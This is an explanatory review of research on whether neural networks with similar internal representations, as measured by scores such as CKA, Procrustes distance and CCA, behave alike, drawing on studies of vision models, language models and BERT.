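# Whether similar internal representations imply similar behaviour in neural networks

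## What is compared, and what similarity could imply

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for every input. Two networks trained on the same task can have very different weights and still give the same labels, so researchers often compare activations to find out whether the networks work alike. They pick a layer in each network, run the same inputs through both, and compute one score for how similar the two sets of activations are. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this representational similarity in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such scores. They distinguish it from functional similarity, which compares only the outputs and so amounts to similarity of behaviour. The question is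 whether a high representational similarity score supports a prediction about functional similarity.

Being able to infer similar behaviour from similar representations would be useful in practice. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, name questions it would help to answer, such as whether knowledge transfers from one model to another, and whether a gap in performance comes from the representation or from the part of the network that uses it. If the inference held, a weakness found in one network, or an explanation of how it recognises objects, would apply to any network with matching activations, and nobody would have to repeat the work. When a network's activations predict brain recordings well, many neuroscientists take this as evidence that the two systems process information similarly, but Braun, Grant and Saxe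 (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, dispute that reading. Whether the inference holds matters more if Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, are right that the representations of different models are converging.

### The representation and the readout

When a network processes *n* inputs, the activations at one layer form a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the representation. Everything after that layer is the readout, a function $g$ that maps each row of $X$ to one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Its behaviour on those inputs is therefore $g(X)$. If the layer is the last one before the output, $g$ is usually a single linear classifier, which multiplies $X$ by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class.

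A second network gives a matrix $Y$ for the same inputs and has its own readout $h$. Subtracting $Y$ from $X$ would not measure their similarity, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. The fifth column of $X$ has no special relation to the fifth column of $Y$, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. Every measure of similarity therefore depends on a choice of which differences to ignore. From here on, the columns of both matrices have mean zero, which most of the measures require.

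### Five measures of similarity

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) became popular through Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It starts from the table $XX^\top$, whose entry for inputs *i* and *j* is the inner product of their two rows, and measures how well the two networks' tables line up:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

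Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation doesn't change its inner products, and a constant multiplier cancels out of the fraction, so neither affects CKA. Stretching one direction relative to another can change the score. Because the formula squares covariances, the directions along which activations vary most dominate the result.

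The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection of one representation onto the other:

$$\mathcal{P}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

If one layer is narrower, its matrix gets extra columns of zeros to match the other's width. Rotating a representation does not change this distance, but rescaling it does, so Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first divide each matrix by its norm. They then report the squared distance, which lies between 0 and 2.

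CCA (canonical correlation analysis) finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left. The usual score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. This score is unchanged by any invertible linear map, including rotation, scaling, stretching and shearing. A good argument for this invariance is that multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights $W$ by its inverse leaves the network's computation unchanged, since $(XA)(A^{-1}W)=XW$. Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless object to it. They prove that once a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every representation of full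 rank, and so cannot tell them apart. They also point out that such maps affect training, since gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions of largest variance.

RSA (representational similarity analysis) comes from neuroscience. For each system, it builds a table of distances between every pair of inputs, and then it correlates the two tables. *Representational geometry* explains that this is attractive because nobody has to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a rank correlation, so only the order of the distances matters. The choice of distance determines which differences RSA ignores. Rotating the activations doesn't change the table if it uses Euclidean distance, but it can if the table uses correlation distance, which first subtracts from each input's activations their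 mean across units.

Nearest-neighbour similarity keeps less of the geometry still. For each input it lists the *k* closest other inputs in each representation, $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$, and averages the overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation does not change this score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score also stays the same even when distances change, as long as each input keeps the same neighbours. The score depends heavily on *k*, and it is 1 for any two representations when *k* equals the number of other inputs.

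An example with eight inputs shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the inputs are drawings that are large or small, red or blue, and striped or plain, in every combination, with each property coded as +1 or −1. A "colour network" has two units. The activation of the first is ten times the size value, and the activation of the second is the colour value. A "pattern network" has the same first unit, but the activation of its second unit is the pattern value.

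| Measure | What it ignores | Score for the two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.9999 (1 = alike) |
| Procrustes distance, squared, after normalising | Rotation; uniform scaling, through the normalising | 0.02 (0 = alike, 2 = furthest) |
| CCA, mean correlation | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 (1 = alike) |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, rank correlation | Rotation, uniform scaling, changes that keep the order of distances | 0.76 (1 = alike) |
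| Nearest-neighbour similarity | Rotation, uniform scaling, changes that keep the neighbours | 0 for *k* = 1; 1 for *k* = 3 |

### The behaviours

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a network gives the right label. The agreement rate of two networks is the share on which they give the same label, right or wrong. Accuracy constrains agreement only loosely. Two networks that are each right on 90 of 100 images may agree on all 100, if they make the same mistakes, or on as few as 80.

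Accuracy on corrupted images is the share of degraded images that a network labels correctly. A common test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers. Robust accuracy is stricter because the change to each image is chosen to cause an error. It is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every change no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$. Testing every such change is impossible, so in practice an attack program searches for one that causes an error. The program may miss some, so the measured figure can overstate the true one.

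Shape bias needs special images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, took pictures of objects and pictures of textures from 16 everyday categories, keeping only those that four standard networks all classified correctly. They then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to choose one of the 16 categories. The score is

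$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

If a network names the shape on 200 of 1,000 such images, the texture on 600, and something else on the other 200, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. In the actual test, humans scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Shape bias does not count answers that name neither category, and Geirhos and colleagues report that a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks. Two networks with equal shape bias can therefore differ a good deal in how often they name either the shape or the texture.

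### From identical to merely similar

If two networks have the same representation for every possible input and the same readout, then $X=Y$ and $g=h$, so their outputs $g(X)$ and $h(Y)$ must be identical. This includes their outputs on corrupted, attacked and cue-conflict images, so accuracy, robust accuracy and shape bias must all match too. The same holds if one representation is a rotated copy of the other and its readout undoes the rotation. Experiments on separately trained networks do not meet these conditions. The representations are only similar, according to a measure that is insensitive to some differences, the comparison covers only a sample of inputs, and the readouts may differ.

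A similarity measure can miss a difference that matters for a task, as the eight drawings show. If the task is to say whether a drawing is red, the colour network can read the answer off one of its units and get all eight right. The pattern network represents only size and pattern, which carry no information about colour, so no readout from it can get more than four right. Yet the linear CKA between the two networks is 0.9999. The example is contrived, but it relies on the ordinary fact that how much activations vary along a direction does not determine how much a task depends on that direction.

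Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out what a high score guarantees. Their opening answer to what similar representations imply about similar function is "Potentially, not very much," but they show that some scores measure how well linear readouts from two networks agree on average. For a given quantity, they fit the best linear readout to each network's activations and take the inner product of the two sets of predictions. They then average this over many randomly chosen quantities, uncorrelated from one input to the next. If the fit penalises large readout weights, the average, suitably normalised, is exactly linear CKA, and if it penalises large predictions instead, the average is the mean squared correlation of CCA. Because these scores average over many tasks, a high score does not guarantee that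 the readouts agree on the single task a network performs. In the example, the two readouts for the red-or-blue task do not overlap at all.

The Procrustes distance gives a firmer guarantee of the same sort. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the distance between suitably normalised representations, Harvey and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average squared difference between readouts}\;\le\;\frac{4\mathcal{P}^2-\mathcal{P}^4}{R}$$

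where *R*, which is never below 2, counts roughly how many dimensions the difference between the two networks' similarity tables is spread over. As the distance shrinks to zero, the average difference between readouts has to shrink with it. The reverse need not happen: when *R* is large, readouts can agree well on average while the Procrustes distance stays large. This makes Procrustes the stricter test, though its promise too is about the average task.

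A guarantee that holds for every task requires a much stronger premise. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar when neither contains any information about the input that the other lacks. Two such representations are equally useful for predicting anything that depends only on the input. But the premise requires exactly equal information, whereas measured similarity is a matter of degree. The conclusion also applies only to ideal readouts, which extract all the available information. Almudévar and Ortega state that two actual readouts may make different predictions.

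The sample of inputs matters because two networks can match on every input in it and still differ on others. Braun and colleagues give an example. If the training inputs never vary along some direction, we can change the first layer's weights along that direction by any amount without affecting any activation or output on those inputs. Any similarity measure computed on them will give the original and changed networks a perfect score. An input that does vary along that direction will then produce different activations and possibly a different answer. Real photographs don't fit this example as neatly, but the problem applies directly to robustness, where researchers often compute similarity on clean images and then ask about corrupted or attacked ones. Comparisons of outputs have the same problem. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks may agree on a test set because its images are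 easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out their differences.

Even the sample size can affect the result. Huh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour similarity on 1,024 image-caption pairs and reported that better language models have representations closer to those of vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that this trend weakens as the number of pairs grows.

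Two networks with the same representation can still behave differently because of their readouts. If their final classifiers are trained for different tasks, their outputs will differ however high the similarity score. Their outputs can also differ when both readouts solve the same task. Suppose a representation contains one number for shape and one for texture, each +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and the readout answers "cat" when a weighted sum of the two is positive. One network weights shape by 0.6 and texture by 0.4, and the other has the weights reversed. On ordinary photographs shape and texture agree, so both networks compute the same sum, +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. For an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, the first network's sum is +0.2 and the second's is −0.2. On such images the first network has a shape bias of 100% and the second has a shape bias of 0%.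 Because their representations are identical for every image, no similarity measure applied to that layer could detect this difference, whichever images were used.

### Equal outputs from different hidden layers

Similar behaviour does not imply similar representations either. Multiplying a layer by $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, as in the argument for CCA, leaves the outputs unchanged, but CKA, Procrustes and RSA may all show a change. For linear networks with one hidden layer, Braun and colleagues derived every setting of the weights that solves a given task perfectly, and found that most of this set allows nearly arbitrary hidden activations. In one of their solutions, the points representing the inputs form the outline of an elephant. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations for 1,024 training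 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set.

Trained networks may not use all this freedom. Among the linear solutions, the training data completely determine the similarity table for those with the smallest weights, and for those that keep activations and readout weights jointly small. Braun and colleagues prove that the latter solutions also best withstand random noise in the weights. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data singles out these solutions. So if separately trained networks do have similar internal representations, some pressure beyond getting the answers right probably caused the similarity.

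Exact equality of outputs over all inputs is more informative. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about networks that end in a linear classifier. If two such networks assign the same probability to every label for every input, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations and the classifier's weight vectors each vary in every direction of the layer. CCA would then give a perfect score, but CKA might not. Nearly equal outputs don't guarantee such a map. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of networks whose probabilities are arbitrarily close but whose last hidden layers are not related by any linear map. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that some with similarly good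 performance had markedly dissimilar representations.

Klabunde and colleagues observe that if two networks behave differently and their final classifiers cannot account for it, their representations must differ at some layer, and a suitable measure should detect the difference. Ding and colleagues had already used this idea to judge the measures, which disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random seed learn similar representations. They proposed that a good measure should give a large distance when a change to the representation alters what the network can do, and a small one when it does not.

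## Sixty-four vision models: does similarity predict accuracy?

The most ambitious argument for inferring behaviour from representations is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks converge on one shared representation as they become more capable, whatever their architecture, training task or kind of data. This representation would be a statistical model of the world that produced the data. If the hypothesis is right, good networks should have similar representations, so when two networks have very different ones, at least one should be weak.

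### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks. For each task they trained a linear classifier on each model's representation and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best accuracy in the set. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured nearest-neighbour similarity within each group, using the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved the most tasks had the most similar representations.

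The mix of models weakens this evidence. Sixty of the 78 were small or medium-sized ResNets trained on dozens of different image collections, many of them synthetic. The weak models may differ from one another simply because they were trained on different images. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* supports this reading, reporting that models tend to be more similar when their training data or tasks overlap.

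Huh and colleagues also found that language models come closer to vision models as they get better at predicting text. To measure closeness, they used captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the images closest to it in the vision model and the captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of these neighbours matched. Language models closer to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But the highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

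Their explanation for convergence is that each additional task rules out some representations, so a network that must do many things has few options left. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best option, and training tends to favour simple solutions. For one idealised case they give a derivation. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best such network has a representation $f$ with

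$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions, and so are the inner products, up to the constant. Real captions leave out most of what an image contains, so the condition fails in practice. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that longer captions gave higher similarity.

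The derivation predicts more agreement between networks than the experiments found. If two networks had the same inner products, linear CKA between them would be 1. Yet Huh and colleagues saw only "a very weak trend" when they first tried CKA, even among models of the same kind. They switched to nearest neighbours, arguing that CKA also counts how far apart unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the derivation implies that distances agree, but nearest-neighbour similarity does not measure distances.

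### Scores inflated by width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that part of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the models. Wide layers raise CKA even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. Take two networks with $d$ units each whose activations on $n$ inputs are independent random noise. The numerator of the CKA formula is then about $nd^2$ and the denominator about $nd(n+d)$, so

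$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, pure noise scores about 0.5 at 1,024 units and about 0.8 at 4,096 units. The effect should be smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions, but it still grows with width. Nearest-neighbour similarity hardly has this problem, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

Depth also inflates similarity scores when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, as Huh and colleagues did. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to be higher just by chance.

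Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the inputs of one network, so that its activations for one image stand next to the other network's activations for a different image, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise by chance. If $\tau$ is the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

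A raw score of 0.85 with $\tau=0.80$ becomes 0.25. The correction for depth repeats the whole search for the best pair of layers after each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Some trend in CKA may survive the correction, since its correlation is still 0.45.

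Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that calculations about random noise carry over to trained networks. In their model, each input has a few of many possible attributes, and a network represents the input by adding up one direction per attribute. Wider layers have room for directions that interfere less, so wide networks could really be more alike. The model also explains why networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between inputs. Two inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any good network, but each network weights the attributes in its own way, which affects the distances.

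If only neighbourhoods converge, the hypothesis offers less support for predictions about behaviour. Two networks that share neighbours would give similar answers if they classified each input by a vote among its nearest inputs. But most classifiers use a linear readout, whose answer depends on the input's position along particular directions, and shared neighbours only loosely constrain that position.

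### Retests with newer models

The link with capability also varies with the data. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that newer language models no longer followed the trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, retested it with 21 language models and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They correlated each language model's nearest-neighbour similarity to DINOv3 with its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia images that Huh and colleagues had used, and 0.26, which was not statistically significant, on a second set with short captions. It was 0.66 on DOCCI, which has long, careful captions. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since the correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length.

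The correlation between similarity and accuracy also depends on the task. On DOCCI, similarity to DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on school science questions, but no significant correlation with accuracy on GSM8K, the mathematics test in which Huh and colleagues had seen a relationship. Herbst and colleagues suggest that similarity to a vision model is related to factual knowledge about the world, which images can also convey, and much less to mathematical reasoning. Vision and language models reached an overlap a little above 0.3 on the sets with good captions. For comparison, two models of the same kind reached about 0.5, so even two good vision models may share only about half of an image's ten nearest neighbours.

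Landau and Keren (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that matching activations do not determine what a representation stands for, because that depends partly on how later parts of the system use it. They are responding to the claim that networks converge on the structure of reality, but their objection is also relevant to behaviour, because similarity scores leave out those later parts, which are the system's readout.

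### Similarity and accuracy gaps on 23 datasets

The studies so far tested whether better models are more alike. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that are more alike have more similar accuracy. They used 64 vision models with about 12 million to 1.4 billion weights. Thirty had learned from labelled images, 20 had learned from images without labels (self-supervised models), and 14 had learned to match images with captions. All had trained on large, varied collections at least the size of ImageNet. They left out models trained on synthetic or specialised images, which made up much of the earlier set of 78 models.

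For each of 23 datasets, they recorded every model's activations at a late layer and computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, using at most 10,000 images. Then they trained a linear classifier on each model's representation and measured its accuracy on separate test images, averaging over three seeds. A pair's accuracy gap is the absolute difference between its two accuracies. If similar representations go with similar accuracy, pairs with higher CKA should have smaller gaps, giving a negative correlation.

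This design is favourable to the inference. Every model gets a new readout of the same type, trained in the same way on the same images, so differences between the models' original readouts cannot interfere. Even so, the result depended on the dataset:

| Kind of dataset | Number | Examples | Do similar pairs have smaller accuracy gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of many kinds of thing | 10 | ImageNet-1k, CIFAR-10 | Varies widely; only weakly on ImageNet-1k |
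| Photographs of one kind of thing | 6 | Flowers, pets, cars | Yes, strongly, except for house numbers |
| Specialised images | 4 | Satellite images, tissue slides, retinal scans | Hardly at all |
| Structured images | 3 | Textures, facial expressions | Yes, strongly, though on few datasets |

On ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, many pairs of models were accurate but had dissimilar representations. The flowers and pets datasets had no such pairs. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer many clues to the right answer, including the background, so models can succeed in different ways, whereas telling flower species apart depends on a few specific features. They point out that some of the varied datasets have little background, because the images are tightly cropped or low in resolution, and may behave more like the flowers. They did not measure the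 amount of background, so the explanation remains a conjecture. They also suggest that the many models trained on ImageNet-1k could have learned features that work well only on that dataset.

Pairs of accurate models with dissimilar representations count against the Platonic hypothesis that good models should be alike. They don't refute the inference from similar representations to similar accuracy, since a counterexample would need a high CKA and a large accuracy gap. But they do make CKA a less useful predictor of that gap. If dissimilar pairs often have small gaps too, knowing that a pair is similar does little to change the gap one should expect.

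The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement with Huh and colleagues. Their set ranged from networks trained on artificial patterns to the best vision models of the time, so much of the trend may reflect whether a model was trained on artificial or ordinary images. Models that were all trained on ordinary photographs don't differ in this way.

### How the choice of inputs changes the score

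Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether similarity measured on one dataset carries over to another. For every two datasets, they correlated the 2,016 CKA scores from one with those from the other. The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in the scores on another. The ranking of model pairs therefore carries over fairly well, but the score of a particular pair may not. For instance, models trained on labelled images were highly similar to one another on pictures of pets and much less so on ImageNet-1k. Scores on photographs of aircraft and on two sets of medical images correlated poorly with those on almost every other dataset.

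The training objective, meaning the task a model trained on, had more effect than architecture or size on how well similarities carried over from one set of images to another. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those between caption-trained and label-trained models carried over worst. One possible reason is that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, and its representation becomes less predictable on images outside them.

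*Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in a 2026 competition on comparing representations, gives one reason CKA depends so much on the inputs. When the images span many categories, most of the score comes from agreement about the categories, and little comes from agreement about individual images within a category. Any two competent classifiers separate dogs from cars, so they get a high score even if they distinguish between dogs differently. When the comparison used only images of dog breeds, this common component disappeared, and models with different architectures disagreed.

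The eight drawings from the previous section are a simple example of the effect. The colour network and the pattern network get a CKA close to 1 because both vary mostly with size. If the comparison uses only the four large drawings, size no longer varies. The colour network then varies only with colour and the pattern network only with pattern, and the CKA between them is 0.

Varied images also changed which models looked most alike. In the competition's set of models, those with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA. *Dogs aren't Cars* attributes this to small models having no room for anything beyond what the task requires. Huh and colleagues had argued that larger models converge because they can reach the best representation. The two claims rest on different measures and different models, so they don't contradict each other outright, but a high CKA between two models is not a sign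 that both are strong.

The dog-breed result fits the strong link that Ciernik and colleagues found on flowers and pets. The images in those datasets hardly differ except in the fine distinctions that the classifier needs, so CKA has to reflect those distinctions. The result does less to explain ImageNet-1k, where the pairs that Ciernik and colleagues highlight have low CKA and equal accuracy. Their explanation, that models can succeed in several ways, accounts for these pairs better. If agreement about broad categories were the main problem, one would expect pairs with high CKA and unequal accuracy.

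Nearest-neighbour similarity also depends on the inputs. With *k* fixed at ten, it falls sharply as the set of inputs grows, but *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that it stays stable if *k* grows in proportion. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000. So vision and language models seem to be similar in which images they place roughly near a given image, but much less similar in which they place closest to it. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, represent common words more similarly than rare ones.

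### Similar accuracy is not the same as similar answers

Ciernik and colleagues' results are about how accurate the models are. They don't show whether two models give the same answers, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared answers directly. They used 19 vision models, some of them untrained, and 20 datasets. Some of the datasets kept the ImageNet labels but changed the images, for example into cue-conflict images, and others set new tasks. As in the other study, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations. They then compared the two readouts' outputs in ten ways, from the confidence given to each class to the pattern of mistakes. One of these was Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two models are right or wrong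 on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}}$$

For two models that are each right on 90 of 100 images, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they fail on the same ten images, they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1. If they fail on entirely different images, they agree on 80 and kappa is about −0.11. The accuracy gap is zero in both cases. But kappa counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they name different classes. Other comparisons capture some of that difference, such as those based on confusion matrices, which count how often a model mistakes one class for another.

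Of the eight similarity measures Bo and colleagues tried, linear CKA and the Procrustes distance corresponded best to behaviour. Linear predictivity, which is popular in neuroscience, corresponded only moderately. It measures how well a weighted sum of one network's units predicts each unit of the other. The ten measures of behaviour agreed with one another better than the measures of representation did, so the choice of similarity measure adds more uncertainty than the choice of behavioural measure. Bo and colleagues note that earlier tests, including the one by Ding and colleagues, had mostly measured behaviour by accuracy alone.

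This is better evidence for the inference than a correlation with accuracy gaps, because it covers the answers themselves. But the untrained models make the test easier, because they have unusual representations and also perform badly. Any measure that separates them from trained models will therefore track behaviour to some extent. On the cue-conflict images, the Procrustes measure clearly separated trained from untrained models, and linear predictivity did not. It is harder to tell how well the same measures predict differences between two good models. Since the readouts were all newly trained, the agreement is between answers the representations can support, which may differ from the answers the original networks would give.

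### Language models that interact

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) studied how well two language models work together. They paired 23 models of 1 to 72 billion weights in every combination, including each model with itself, which gave 276 pairs. For each pair, they averaged linear CKA over all combinations of layers, using ordinary text as input. The pairs then played four games that reward cooperation and did four creative tasks.

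In the word-guessing game, one model picks a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the word from the hint and the secret word's first letter. In the public goods game, each model decides how much money to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 30% and the two players split it equally, so each dollar paid in returns 65 cents to each of them. A player who pays in alone therefore loses money, but both gain if both pay in. In one of the other two games, the players divide a dollar, and their requests must not total more than a dollar. In the other, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average of both players' numbers.

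Pairs of models with more similar representations cooperated better. In the word game, the fitted trend gives about 66% more correct guesses for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also produced less novel work in the creative tasks, which included stories and haiku, though the size and statistical significance of the drop varied between tasks. Both effects remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for the models' sizes and differences in performance. Similarity in the early layers was the best predictor, which they interpret as a sign that a shared understanding of words may be responsible.

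The highest similarity scores came from models paired with themselves, with Microsoft's phi-4 scoring the highest at 0.92. The two models in such a pair share their readout and training as well as their representation. The 66% figure therefore compares a pair of different models with what may be two copies of the same model, and some of the rise could come from things that CKA does not measure. Potter and colleagues argue that giving a hint and interpreting one are different skills, so even a model playing with itself is not guaranteed to succeed. The lowest score came from two models of different sizes in Google's Gemma 3 family, so a common origin does not guarantee similarity either.

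These games reward anticipating the partner, which doesn't require giving identical answers. Two models dividing a dollar do well if one asks for 70 cents and the other for 30. Similar representations may help models anticipate each other, but they may also be a by-product of similar training. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that overlap in training data makes representations more alike. That overlap could also give two models the same word associations and the same habits in a game, through their readouts as much as through their representations. Comparing finished models cannot separate these possibilities, because models that differ in their representations usually differ in their training too.

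## Representations altered on purpose: when the score misses what matters

One way to test a similarity score is to change a single network's representation in a known way and measure how the score and the network's behaviour change. If a network can lose much of its ability while the score barely changes, then a high score between two separately trained networks guarantees little about whether they behave alike.

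### Features with little variance

Suppose network A has two independent features, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1, and network B keeps only the first. With $n$ inputs, the numerator of the CKA formula is $(100n)^2$, and the two terms in the denominator are $n\sqrt{100^2+1^2}$ and $100n$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100\sqrt{10001}}=\frac{100}{\sqrt{10001}}\approx 0.99995$$

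The squared Procrustes distance after normalising is about 0.01 out of a possible 2. CCA gives a correlation of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so its mean over A's two dimensions is 0.5. The usual mean covers only the narrower layer's dimensions, and B has just one, so the score is a perfect 1. But, as with colour in the eight drawings, a readout from B can do no better than chance on anything that depends on the second feature.

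The same calculation works for any representation and a copy that lacks some of its principal components. These are the uncorrelated directions of a representation, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If the variances are $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the scores are:

| Measure | Score between the original and the reduced copy | Two-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $\sqrt{\sum_{\text{kept}}v_i^2\,/\,\sum_{\text{all}}v_i^2}$ | 0.99995 |
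| Procrustes distance, squared, after normalising | $2-2\sqrt{\sum_{\text{kept}}v_i\,/\,\sum_{\text{all}}v_i}$ | 0.01 |
| CCA, mean over the original's dimensions | number kept / number in all | 0.5 |

Because CKA squares the variances, a component with a hundredth of the largest component's variance gets only a ten-thousandth of its weight. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to CCA except for these extra weights. CCA lacks them, so a direction that contains only noise counts as much as the one the task depends on.

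Some features that trained networks rely on explain little of the variance in their activations. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues discuss a small network that answered two yes-or-no questions about strings of binary inputs, one depending on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network answered both perfectly on new data, using the same kind of linear readout of the last hidden layer for each. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported the experiments, measures this share by how well a linear regression predicts the activations from the feature's value. If each feature were a single principal component, deleting the hard one would leave the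 layer's CKA with the original at 0.995 or higher.

The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. Measured by RSA, the network that computed both features was very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

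The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. It also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ask whether "bias" is the right word, since some of the gap reflects real differences in computation. The name matters little for predicting behaviour, because the network's answers depend on both features equally.

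### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues carried out the deletion on BERT, a Google language model whose base version has 768 units per layer. They recorded a layer's activations and removed principal components, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured how well a linear probe could tell positive from negative sentences, and how far the reduced representation was from the original.

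A distance counted as detectable if it exceeded the distance between two BERTs trained from different seeds. With the last layer intact, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

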